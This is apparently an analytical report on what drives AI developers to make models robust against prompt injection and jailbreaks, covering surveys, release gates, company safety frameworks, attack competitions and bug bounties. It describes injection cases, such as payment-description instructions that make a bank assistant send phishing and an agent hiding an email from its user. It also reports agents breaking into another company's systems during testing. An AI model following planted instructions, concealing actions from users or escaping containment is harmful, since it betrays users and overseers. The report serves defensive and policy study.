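Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses, because a company can't simply average in a loss that would destroy it. Their calculation also covers only the company's own loss. In the $30 million example, a developer following the 37% rule would spend at most $2.2 million based on its own share of the harm, but the limit would be $11 million if it counted everyone's losses.

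### Customers who will not connect an unsafe agent

Robustness can also bring in revenue, which the calculations above leave out. An agent is worth more to a customer who trusts it with email, payments or company files. In the $10 million defence example, the developer's benefit was $4 million less than the cost. If the defence also added more than $4 million in profit, the developer would pay for it without any change in the law.

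Business customers are the most likely to provide that revenue. They have their own money and customers to protect, buy in large amounts, and can hire experts to test a product before they connect it to anything important. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe how their company, Blue41, tested the assistant of a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They found that an attacker could send a customer two cents, with instructions planted in the payment description, and make the assistant deliver a convincing phishing message. The attack was a demonstration, and Blue41 has a commercial interest in publicizing it, but the case does show a bank letting outsiders look for a weakness that its customers could hardly have found themselves.

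Reputation can also give a company a reason to make its model robust when failures are public. In 2016, Twitter users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist messages, and the company faced a strong backlash. Raff and colleagues judge that reviewing Tay's updates before release would have cost little compared with the damage to Microsoft's image. But a company's reputation suffers only if people learn that a product failed and know who made it. For example, if an agent leaks a file and the victim never learns how the attacker got it, the developer loses no customers.

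These pressures probably affect some products much more than others. Banks that buy agents can test the developer's claims and refuse to connect the product to their systems, whereas most users of a free chatbot can't test it, and some of the people harmed by a jailbreak will never have been the developer's customers.

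## What inside a company decides whether robustness gets built?

A company that would gain from a robust model may still not build one. It needs someone on staff with knowledge of the attacks, time to work on them and the authority to delay a product. Four studies of people who work with machine learning suggest that ordinary companies often lack at least one of these. The studies cover adversarial machine learning as a whole, including corrupted training data and copied models, so their results aren't only about robustness.

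### Interviews and surveys of practitioners

For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed the developer in charge of machine learning models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations, most of them in the United States or Europe. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 were in security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare.

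All 28 organisations said that the security of their AI systems was important to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. Only five had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools, although the paper's introduction gives this figure as 25 of 28. The *Ares* paper attributes the word "futuristic" to the organisations in general, but it came from one security analyst, who was more worried about fraudulent emails and ordinary malware.

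Several organisations assumed that someone else had dealt with the problem. Security analysts expected popular machine learning libraries to be secure already. Ten of the organisations used models run by a cloud provider, and one respondent expected the provider to make those models robust.

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) collected anonymous questionnaires from 139 practitioners. Twenty-four said someone had circumvented one of their AI systems, but only five described what was clearly an attack on machine learning. Three of those five attacks used altered inputs, and in two of these cases the respondent doubted that anyone had altered the inputs on purpose.

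The survey also covered seven kinds of protection, such as documentation or an incident response plan. Organisations had more of these protections if they had experienced a circumvention (p = 0.012), if they thought an attack was likely (p = 0.013) or if they had used AI for longer (p = 0.004). Larger organisations didn't have significantly more.

This suggests that companies protect their models after something has gone wrong. But protecting models could also lead companies to notice more attacks, because protection can include monitoring. The protections were mostly general, so the survey doesn't show that these companies had more robust models. The survey probably also overstates what practitioners know, since the researchers recruited some participants from an online community for a robustness testing tool.

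Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, looked for the reasons behind missing defences. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers whom they hired through the freelancing site Upwork, and left security out of the job advertisement so as not to attract people who already cared about it. Nearly half had never heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had put a defence in place. The researchers found three groups of obstacles:

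1. **Motivation.** Participants learned what their projects, clients and training courses required, and these almost never included attacks. One had taken security courses only to convince large clients, so clients can evidently change what staff learn. But participants doubted that clients knew enough to ask about attacks on models.
2. **Assessment.** Only one participant had tested a model against attacks before release, and none monitored models for attacks in use. One worked for a company that let customers query its models over the internet, but believed that an attacker would first have to break into the company's own systems.
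3. **Structure and goals.** Machine learning staff rarely worked with security staff, and nobody had clear responsibility for protecting models. Participants variously assigned it to the security team, the web developers or the owner of the company. Several said that short deadlines left no time for defences.

Lost accuracy was another obstacle. One participant said that a bank cares about accuracy because errors cost it money, so the security staff should adapt rather than the model developers. Others would accept less accuracy if the threat were serious enough. Trading some accuracy for robustness may therefore fail even when it would benefit the company, because one team's figures get worse and another team gets the credit.

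Interviews with 21 freelancers can show that these obstacles exist, but not how common they are. Most participants built forecasting or classification models for a single business, and fewer people have reason to attack such models than a public chatbot.

The most recent study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), adds little. It surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference, and 15 students. About two thirds of the professionals thought security measures would mainly affect a model's accuracy, rather than its speed or general performance. Those with a security background were more concerned about attacks, but the link between concern and a machine learning background wasn't statistically significant.

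That contrast is weak. For work experience, the p-values were 0.035 for security and 0.056 for machine learning, a negligible difference in a sample of 12. The study also can't directly compare industry with academia, because the students answered different questions from the professionals and did so after two hacking exercises. Kakkad and colleagues call the evidence from the professionals exploratory.

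### From ordinary companies to frontier laboratories

None of these studies was designed to sample the few companies that build the most capable models, and some of the obstacles clearly don't apply there. Anthropic and OpenAI employ specialists in adversarial attacks, publish research on such attacks and test models before release, so a lack of knowledge can't explain much of any failure to build robustness at those companies.

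Competing goals probably carry over to frontier laboratories. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, says that work on reducing risk needs cooperation and sometimes sacrifices from several parts of the company, and can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial ...". A company has little reason to exaggerate this problem in its own policy, so the statement is better evidence about a frontier laboratory than interviews with freelancers.

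The studies also matter for frontier laboratories because ordinary companies are their customers. A company that connects a chatbot to its own files may assume, like the respondent in 2020, that the supplier has made the chatbot robust. If the supplier assumes that the customer will add filters and limit the chatbot's permissions, perhaps neither will protect it against attacks.

Companies have tried or proposed several ways to change this from within. The only before-and-after figures below come from ordinary software. The other practices are in use or recommended, but their effect on robustness is unmeasured.

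### Security experts in product teams

In July 2001, a computer worm called Code Red spread through Microsoft's web server software because of an error in a single line of code. The following January, Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months and paired its security experts with developers to fix known security bugs. The resulting working methods became the Security Development Lifecycle, which other large software companies later adopted.

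According to Kumar and colleagues, who all worked at Microsoft, the number of reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91% between two versions of Microsoft's database software, SQL Server. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the new methods, because the products changed in other ways and the number of reported vulnerabilities depends on how hard people look for them. But a fall of 91% is large enough that the new methods probably contributed to it.

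The gain might be smaller for AI models, which have no faulty line of code that a programmer can correct for good. A fix for one jailbreak may not stop a reworded version. Red teamers in a product team could still find weaknesses while there is time to change the product, and they could explain attacks to colleagues who have never seen one.

Some teams already do this informally. One data scientist whom Mink and colleagues interviewed would tell the team, "I'll give you a treat if you can break the model". The team looked for unusual inputs that caused errors, but did not try to think like an attacker.

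Where red teamers sit in the company also affects what they can do. If they report to the product's manager, the person who decides their pay also wants to launch on time. A separate team can be more candid but is easier to ignore. One participant said of the company's security team, "we live in two different sets of worlds". As a compromise, red teamers can work alongside the developers but report to the head of security.

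Anthropic has set its red team an unusually concrete goal. Among its plans for models that could automate AI research, its policy says that its own testers should become better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. (A bug bounty pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report.)

Comparing the two groups' findings would also give a rough idea of how many weaknesses remain. Suppose internal testers find 40 jailbreaks, outsiders find 30, and 20 are on both lists. The internal testers have then found two thirds of the outsiders' jailbreaks. If the groups searched independently, the internal testers probably found about two thirds of all jailbreaks, which puts the total at about 60. The groups found 50 between them, so about ten are still unknown. The true number is probably higher, because both groups tend to miss the hardest ones. A company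 could also reach Anthropic's goal by making its bounty programme worse, so the outsiders' results need to be good in their own right.

### Attack tests during training

Developers can attack the intermediate versions of a model that they save during training, instead of waiting for the finished one. Kumar and colleagues similarly recommended that ordinary companies run automated attack tests whenever a developer changes the software.

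An early test saves money if it finds a weakness that would be more expensive to fix later. Let *q* be the chance that it finds one, *L* the cost of fixing the weakness just before launch, *E* the cost of fixing it early, and *T* the cost of the tests. Early testing then pays when

q × (L − E) > T

Suppose, with invented figures, that a late fix costs $5 million in retraining and delay, an early fix costs $1 million, and the chance of finding a weakness is 30%. Early tests are then worth up to $1.2 million, which is 30% of the $4 million difference. If the developer would respond to a late discovery with a quick filter instead of retraining, the late cost *L* is much smaller and early tests benefit the company much less, although the model stays weak.

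In August 2026, OpenAI said it was introducing security safeguards and alignment safeguards, which are meant to make a model act as its developer intends, earlier in development, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports extra controls during reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for success, to discourage the model from cheating, deceiving people and getting round safeguards. These measures concern the model's own conduct more than attacks by outsiders.

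Attack tests during training can miss weaknesses if the developer also trains the model on the same attacks. The model may then resist only those attacks, like the trained defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. A company therefore still needs a final test with attacks that its training team hasn't seen.

### A named owner

When nobody is responsible for a model's robustness, staff who notice a problem can reasonably assume someone else will deal with it. Making one person responsible removes that excuse. Mink and colleagues recommend that companies appoint people to promote security within their machine learning teams, but they haven't tested whether this leads to more defences.

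Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is to carry out its policy on catastrophic risks. The officer's duties include approving decisions to train or release models, reviewing major contracts and making sure the work has enough resources. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and any complaint about the officer can go to a board member.

This person owns a policy, but a company could give someone similar authority over the rate at which attacks succeed against its agents. But an owner who can't assign staff or delay a launch will just be the person to blame. An owner who also designs the test has a reason to choose weak attacks, so someone else should run it.

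### Pay tied to security

Companies can also tie managers' pay to security. In May 2024, after hackers linked to China broke into American officials' email accounts, Microsoft announced that part of its top executives' pay would depend on progress towards security goals. The change was part of a wider programme called the Secure Future Initiative.

It is hard to tell whether the change worked. In July 2025, attackers broke into many organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, so serious weaknesses remained, but nobody knows how many there would have been under the old pay rules. The initiative also changed many other things, and it concerned the company's security in general rather than the robustness of AI models.

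A security bonus has to be large enough to change an executive's decision. Suppose an executive can earn $100,000 for meeting a security goal and $300,000 for launching a product on time. If meeting the goal requires a delay, the executive earns $200,000 less by choosing security. A larger security bonus would fix this, but it would also increase the temptation to manipulate the measure. A bonus based on an attack success rate therefore needs a fixed test run by someone outside the executive's team.

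### Release gates

A release gate is a condition that a model must meet before the company may deploy it. It requires the person who wants to launch to show that the model is ready, instead of leaving the person who wants a delay to persuade everyone else.

A release gate for robustness needs a threshold, a test and a rule for what happens when a model fails. Cisco's proposed thresholds, for example, would hold a release for review if certain attack success rates rose. A small test can easily let a weak model through. Suppose a model passes if its attack success rate is below 1% in a test of 200 independent attempts. A model with a true rate of 2% still has a 9% chance of passing, because it passes if at most one attack succeeds. If the developer runs the test up to five times, making minor changes that don't improve the model, the chance of passing at least once rises to 37%. The company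 should therefore limit retests or count the results of all of them.

A gate can also fail because the company relaxes it. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy. Its policy updates (2026) list several lapses, including a round of evaluations that was three days late and some tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Its new policy extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, a change the company said would avoid rushed, poorer tests.

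That may have been a sensible correction, and few companies publish their own lapses. But a company that writes its own rules can always respond to a missed deadline by changing the deadline, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is correcting a mistake or backing away from its commitment.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI require of safeguards

The best-known gates in AI are company frameworks for severe risks. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect since July 2026, covers four thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, "High" for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier and "Critical" for models that could open new ones.

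| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards | For models that could help people with basic training make such weapons: classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, access controls, red teaming and bounties | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, before release at High and also during development at Critical |
| Who advises | Internal experts, and usually trusted outsiders | Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders |
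| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership |
| Role of the board | Receives the decision, and in some cases must approve it | A board committee oversees the decision |

Anthropic's requirement comes closer to a robustness standard, because someone could run the same attacks on the old and new classifiers and compare the results. But the policy's table of requirements doesn't state an attack success rate or a number of attempts, and the policy says Anthropic can't guarantee success against attackers who keep adapting. OpenAI's wording covers any kind of safeguard, but people have to judge how much protection is sufficient.

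At both OpenAI and Anthropic, senior executives can overrule their safety advisers. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the Safety Advisory Group can recommend a release, more testing or stronger protection, but leadership makes the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve if the case for going ahead depends largely on the risks that other developers already create.

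Outsiders have less power. Anthropic requires an external review only when a model is above its threshold for automating AI research and the company has removed important information from the public version of its risk report. The Trust can also ask for a review. The reviewers publish their opinion but can't stop a release. Outside evaluators embedded in a company couldn't stop one either, unless the company gave them a veto.

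Both frameworks also make allowances for competition. OpenAI may change its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025). By contrast, GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's early policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of risk.

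Version 3 replaced that promise with a conditional one. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It can still choose to pause in other cases. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

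This argument works in the previous section's invented release game if both developers can make a binding promise to wait as long as the other waits. Neither could then release alone, so each would compare $8 million from waiting with $5 million from releasing together, and both would wait. But the promises only work if each developer can check what the other is doing, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether its conditions apply.

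Both frameworks also cover only catastrophic or severe harm, so a model could satisfy them even if planted instructions regularly made it leak customers' emails. A company that wants a gate for that kind of attack has to set one separately.

### Work stopped in 2026

Both companies stopped some of their work in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused some of its work with advanced models that could run code or use the internet. It added stricter isolation, continuous security testing and a monitoring system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem.

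Astra, a new model not involved in the break-in, was a second reason for caution. In August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company paused any work on the model that didn't meet its new security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said the company had to focus on bringing training runs up to the new requirements. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes her as saying that people would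 be "unable to proceed with their workloads" until then.

The new monitoring increased the computing required by about 20%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI later held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as it explains in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November.

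Anthropic found that its models had broken into real systems during tests. In a 31 August post, it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

These were mainly failures to contain agents. No outsider had chosen inputs to make the models misbehave, so a model that resisted every jailbreak could have caused the same incidents. Some of the new protections should still help against attackers. For instance, planted instructions can do less damage if an agent has limited access to the internet and other software.

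The pauses show that a developer will give up time and computing for security when the danger is clear enough. They also fit the 2022 survey, in which organisations that had experienced a circumvention had more protections. But Axios reports that OpenAI denied simply reacting to the break-in, and its framework already required safeguards during development for a Critical model. The break-in and the finding about Astra were only weeks apart, so we can't tell how much of the delay was due to the framework's requirement and how much to embarrassment over the break-in.

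## Do public attack competitions change what developers build?

A public attack competition pays outsiders to attack several companies' models under the same rules. It might change what developers build by giving them attacks to train against and by producing scores that customers can compare. The best-documented example is the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which Gray Swan ran for three weeks. On a later test built from such attacks, Anthropic's models have improved and OpenAI's have barely changed, but it is hard to tell how much the competitions influenced these results.

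### How the Arena worked

The Arena offered $40,000 in prizes and attracted 464 participants. Dziemian and colleagues, who include staff of Gray Swan, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and two government institutes, describe 41 scenarios in which an agent does an ordinary job, such as sorting email, reviewing code or handling bookings on a screen. An attack had four steps:

1. The participant picked a scenario and a model. The website hid the models' names behind random ones that differed for each participant.
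2. The participant read the conversation so far and wrote text for one place that an outsider might control, such as a product review or a web page.
3. The agent read the text and carried on working, and the participant saw its response.
4. A participant who thought the attack had worked could submit it to the judges.

Most scenarios used two automatic judges. A simple program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's final answer, mainly on whether it hid the attack from the user. In one scenario, the agent had to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, so that a user who saw only the summary would have no reason to suspect anything.

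This second condition makes the ASR lower than the rate of harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also passed the second judge's check. The 16% rate of harmful actions would matter more to a user who lost money.

Participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and submitted 67,634 of them for judging. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, which is 12.8% of submissions or 3.2% of attempts. The Arena reports the share of attempts, which ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5%, participants beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, after about 12,000 attempts. They beat Gemini in all 37.

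The prizes came to less than $5 per successful attack, so a contest like this is a cheap way to collect attacks, even if running it costs much more.

### What the attackers knew

Participants had advantages that real attackers seldom have. They could read the whole conversation before writing anything, and they knew which action the agent had to take. Gray Swan also asked companies to switch off their filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single planted message. An attacker who can plant several messages, or who doesn't mind if the user finds out, might succeed more often.

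The models also differed in whether they used extended reasoning. Most ran without it, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had it switched on, and Gemini still had the worst result.

Effort was uneven, because participants could move freely between models and a few skilled people had a large influence on the results. Gemini received about 19,600 attempts, far more than Opus 4.5. This probably doesn't explain the ranking, because most models faced between 130 and 160 different participants and successes built up at a fairly steady rate. A higher number of attempts did not in itself mean a higher ASR. The broad order of the models is more reliable than the exact percentages.

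### Where the attacks go

After the contest, Gray Swan replayed 2,679 successful attacks, trying each one on every model. Only 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5, and 53% worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. The 44 of these attacks that had originally beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had originally beaten Qwen worked on Opus 4.5.

A benchmark's score therefore depends heavily on where its attacks came from. If most come from weak models, a strong model will look almost immune. The attacks most informative about strong models are scarce, and those 44 made up less than 2% of the collection.

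Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation received everything. The public got the testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed against every closed model. The stated purpose of sharing the data is robustness research, which allows developers to train on it.

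Developers already trained against such attacks before the Arena existed. According to a 2024 model card that Willison quotes, Anthropic had built its own collections of prompt injections and trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet on adversarial interactions. More recently, OpenAI trained an automated attacker called GPT-Red and used the prompt injections it generated to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on a replica of the Arena, so the contest has given developers a way to measure their attackers as well as their models.

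### Why Anthropic changed its benchmark

Anthropic used to report results on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which came from an earlier Gray Swan competition. In November 2025, the leading models' scores on it still differed. The Decoder reports attack success rates as high as 92% for rival models, compared with 63% for Opus 4.5 at 100 attempts.

About seven months later, Anthropic announced in the Claude Sonnet 5 card that it was retiring the benchmark. Its models had been at or near the maximum score for several releases, so the results no longer distinguished one model from the next, and a developer gains little from improving on such a test.

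The replacement is Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark. The first version that Anthropic reported had 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which the testers picked because they worked on many of the models tested. Unlike the old benchmark, it covers agents that operate a computer through its screen, and it shows differences between models within 15 attempts. But because the benchmark changed, readers can't follow Claude's progress from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 on a single test.

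### Scores by generation

In July 2026, Anthropic's card for Opus 5 gave these results:

| Model | Developer | ASR within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
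| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the attack success rate fell by almost two thirds. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, it fell by 4%. The comparison between companies isn't exact, because Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards but tested its rivals' models as the public gets them, which may have included safeguards. If they did, the true gap between the models is larger than the table shows.

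The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% is only 3.5 percentage points. If the rate is an average over the 28 scenarios, each scenario accounts for about 3.6 points, so a single scenario that went from always failing to never failing could produce the whole improvement. Anthropic's other tests provide stronger evidence. The results below are for models with extended reasoning and no added safeguards.

| Test | Broken with Opus 4.8 | Broken with Opus 5 |
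|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 23 of 40 scenarios | 13 of 40 |
| Operating a computer, 200 attempts | 7 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing, 10 attempts | 81 of 129 | 11 of 129 |

The coding result may overstate the newer model's robustness, since Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, had practised on earlier models. The browsing result is more convincing, because the change is so large and Anthropic says the test environments never appeared in training. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that the headline figure of zero successful browser attacks applies only with Anthropic's strongest safeguards. Without them, 3.7% of attempts succeeded.

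### A harder test two months later

In September, Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 reported results on an enlarged benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The attack success rate within 15 attempts was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 6.5% for Fable 5. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, at 9.2%, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%.

Opus 5 scored 4.8% on this version, up from 2.0% in July. If it still scored 2.0% on the original 28 scenarios and the overall score is an average over scenarios, it must have scored about 13.5% on the nine new ones. Anthropic had also begun testing with some of its classifiers on, which pass certain requests to the older Opus 4.8, but found that this made little difference to robustness on this benchmark. Adding new attacks therefore seems to have changed the score almost as much as moving from Opus 4.8 to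 Opus 5 did, so only scores from the same version of the test are comparable.

Gray Swan also built a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. It broke Opus 5 in all 40 coding scenarios and succeeded in 91% of attempts. Against Sonnet 5, which had looked weaker than Opus 5 on the July benchmark, it succeeded in only 19% of attempts. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test because the attacker trains on the same scenarios it is tested on. Even so, Opus 5, like the earlier defences, did well against old attacks and badly against adaptive ones. Schneier on Security argues that the July results show developers getting much better at blocking prompt injection in specific cases, but that they can't prevent it in general.

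The result for Fable 5.1 shows how one safeguard can undermine another. The stronger attacker succeeded in 57% of attempts, and every success came from a request that a classifier had passed to Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The classifier is meant to prevent cybersecurity misuse, but in this test it exposed users to prompt injection by passing their requests to a weaker model.

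### Why one company improved more

What Anthropic and OpenAI had in common can't by itself explain why their scores moved so differently. Both companies took part in the Arena and could receive attacks on their own models. Both also sell agents and released more capable models in 2026.

**Training on similar attacks** could explain both companies' results. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), only about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. One class of attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against the older GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against Sol. OpenAI therefore made its model more robust against the attacks it trained on, though some of that gain may have come before GPT-5.5.

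The gain didn't carry over to Gray Swan's benchmark. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect attacks, the three versions of GPT-5.6 rank in the opposite order, with Luna the most robust at 2.94% and Sol the least at 3.77%. These are averages over single attempts, so they aren't comparable with Sol's 20.0% after 15 attempts, but the reversed order suggests that the two companies' tests measure different things. If Anthropic's training attacks resembled Gray Swan's more closely, that alone could explain much of the difference, but the system cards don't show whether they did.

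**The choice of benchmark** affects which improvements the public sees. Anthropic proposed the Arena and helped design its scenarios, and its models did best, which gave it a good reason to publish the results of a similar test. OpenAI's scores in the table above come from a competitor's document. VentureBeat found that Anthropic published injection tests for four kinds of agent use, OpenAI for one and Google for none, much the same pattern as in its comparison of earlier models. This helps explain why a test that favours Claude is so prominent, but not why Opus 5 did better on it than Opus 4.8.

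**General progress** is the weakest explanation. GPT-5.6 hardly improved on GPT-5.5 on this benchmark. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 is less capable than its Opus and Mythos models, yet it was the most robust of them in the browser test without safeguards, with an attack success rate of 0.93% compared with 29.7% for Mythos 5. Training seems to matter more than capability, as in the earlier comparison of capability and robustness across 13 models.

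**Commercial demand** gives a company a reason to do that training. Anthropic sells agents that write code and use a browser, so robustness can win it customers. The timing also fits, since the 2024 model card described the training against injections alongside a new feature that let Claude operate a computer. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Anthropic also improved its classifiers after releasing an early version of its browser extension. OpenAI has a similar reason to act, so demand can explain the difference only if Anthropic's customers care more about robustness or Anthropic responded more strongly.

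Publicity seems to have been a smaller motive. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who found Opus 5's resistance to prompt injection more exciting than its other scores but said it was "a bit buried in the system card". A company that had improved its model mainly to raise its public ranking would probably have made the result more prominent.

Most likely, both companies trained against the attacks they measured, for commercial reasons, and Gray Swan's contests gave Anthropic one of its measures. The contests may have sped up this work by supplying attacks that Anthropic's staff would not have thought of. But we have only two companies and one step between generations for each, so we can't separate that effect from everything else that changed.

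### What a fair test would need

An experiment could measure the effect of sharing attacks. After the next contest, the organiser would split the scenarios at random into two groups. Developers would receive the attacks from group A, while a body such as AISI kept those from group B secret from all of them. The organiser would then test each developer's current model and its next one on both groups:

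effect of sharing = (fall in ASR on group A) − (fall in ASR on group B)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the ASR falls from 20% to 8% on group A and from 20% to 15% on group B. Sharing the attacks then accounts for seven points of the twelve-point drop on group A. The other five could come from general progress, other safety training, or training on group A's attacks, if that also helped the model resist group B's. To tell these explanations apart, the organiser would need at least one developer that received no attacks.

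This experiment would test the value of the data, but not of public scores. To test the scores, the organiser could announce in advance that it would publish results for some classes of attack and keep the others private. If developers improved more on the published classes, the scores would be changing what they build.

All the models would need the same safeguards, reasoning settings and number of attempts. Mislabelling even one setting can change the results considerably. In September, Gray Swan found that some tests labelled as running without reasoning had used it. The corrected attack success rate for Opus 5 operating a computer without reasoning was 3.57% instead of 0.39%, although part of the increase may come from requests that the classifiers passed to Opus 4.8.

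A fair comparison would also require attackers to spend equal effort on every model. Models that participants attack directly tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark because the attacks suit their weaknesses, so Anthropic now leaves them out of its comparison. This is fairer than including them, but the published scores then measure how well models resist attacks designed for other models.

The experiment would have to be much larger than the present benchmark. If each scenario gives one independent result, either broken or not, the organiser would need about 900 scenarios per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in ASR from 20% to 15%. Gray Swan hopes to run a contest every quarter. If each contest added about 40 scenarios, collecting 900 would take more than five years. The organiser would need fewer if it ran the old and new models on the same scenarios or looked only for larger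 effects.

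## Can bounties and outside testers reward the finding of weaknesses?

Bounties and outside testers can reward the finding of weaknesses, but the developer usually decides what outsiders may test and often what they may publish. Without such rewards, a developer has good reasons not to look. Suppose developer A's model has 20 serious weaknesses and a thorough search finds 15 of them, while developer B's model has 60 and a brief search finds 10. If both developers publish and fix what they found, A looks worse even though its model has five weaknesses left and B's has 50.

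An outsider who finds one of those 50 may earn nothing for it. Testing a model's safeguards can also break the developer's terms of service, so the outsider risks losing their account or being sued. Criminals would ignore the terms, so the terms mostly discourage people who would have reported the problem.

### How a bounty works

A bug bounty gives outsiders permission to test as well as a payment. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) worked as follows:

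1. OpenAI set the scope, which was one product, ChatGPT agent, and one goal, a single jailbreak that would get it to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers.
2. Researchers applied, and OpenAI chose whom to admit.
3. Those it admitted signed a non-disclosure agreement covering all their prompts, the model's answers and anything they found.
4. The first person to succeed would get $25,000. The first team to answer all ten questions with several jailbreaks would get $10,000, and OpenAI could give smaller awards for partial success.

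A universal jailbreak works on every question. Developers pay most for these because an attacker who has one doesn't need to find another for each new question.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered the same prizes, but the jailbreak also had to avoid setting off OpenAI's moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled the top reward to $50,000 and turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme. The announcement doesn't give the results of earlier rounds, including whether anyone had won.

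### Two challenges for Anthropic's classifiers

In Anthropic's first bounty for its Constitutional Classifiers, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a version of Claude protected by the prototype, according to an Anthropic post quoted by Willison. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one.

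Anthropic then opened a demonstration version to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. The challenge had eight levels. Anthropic offered $20,000 to the first participant to pass them all with one universal jailbreak, and $10,000 to the first to pass them all using different jailbreaks.

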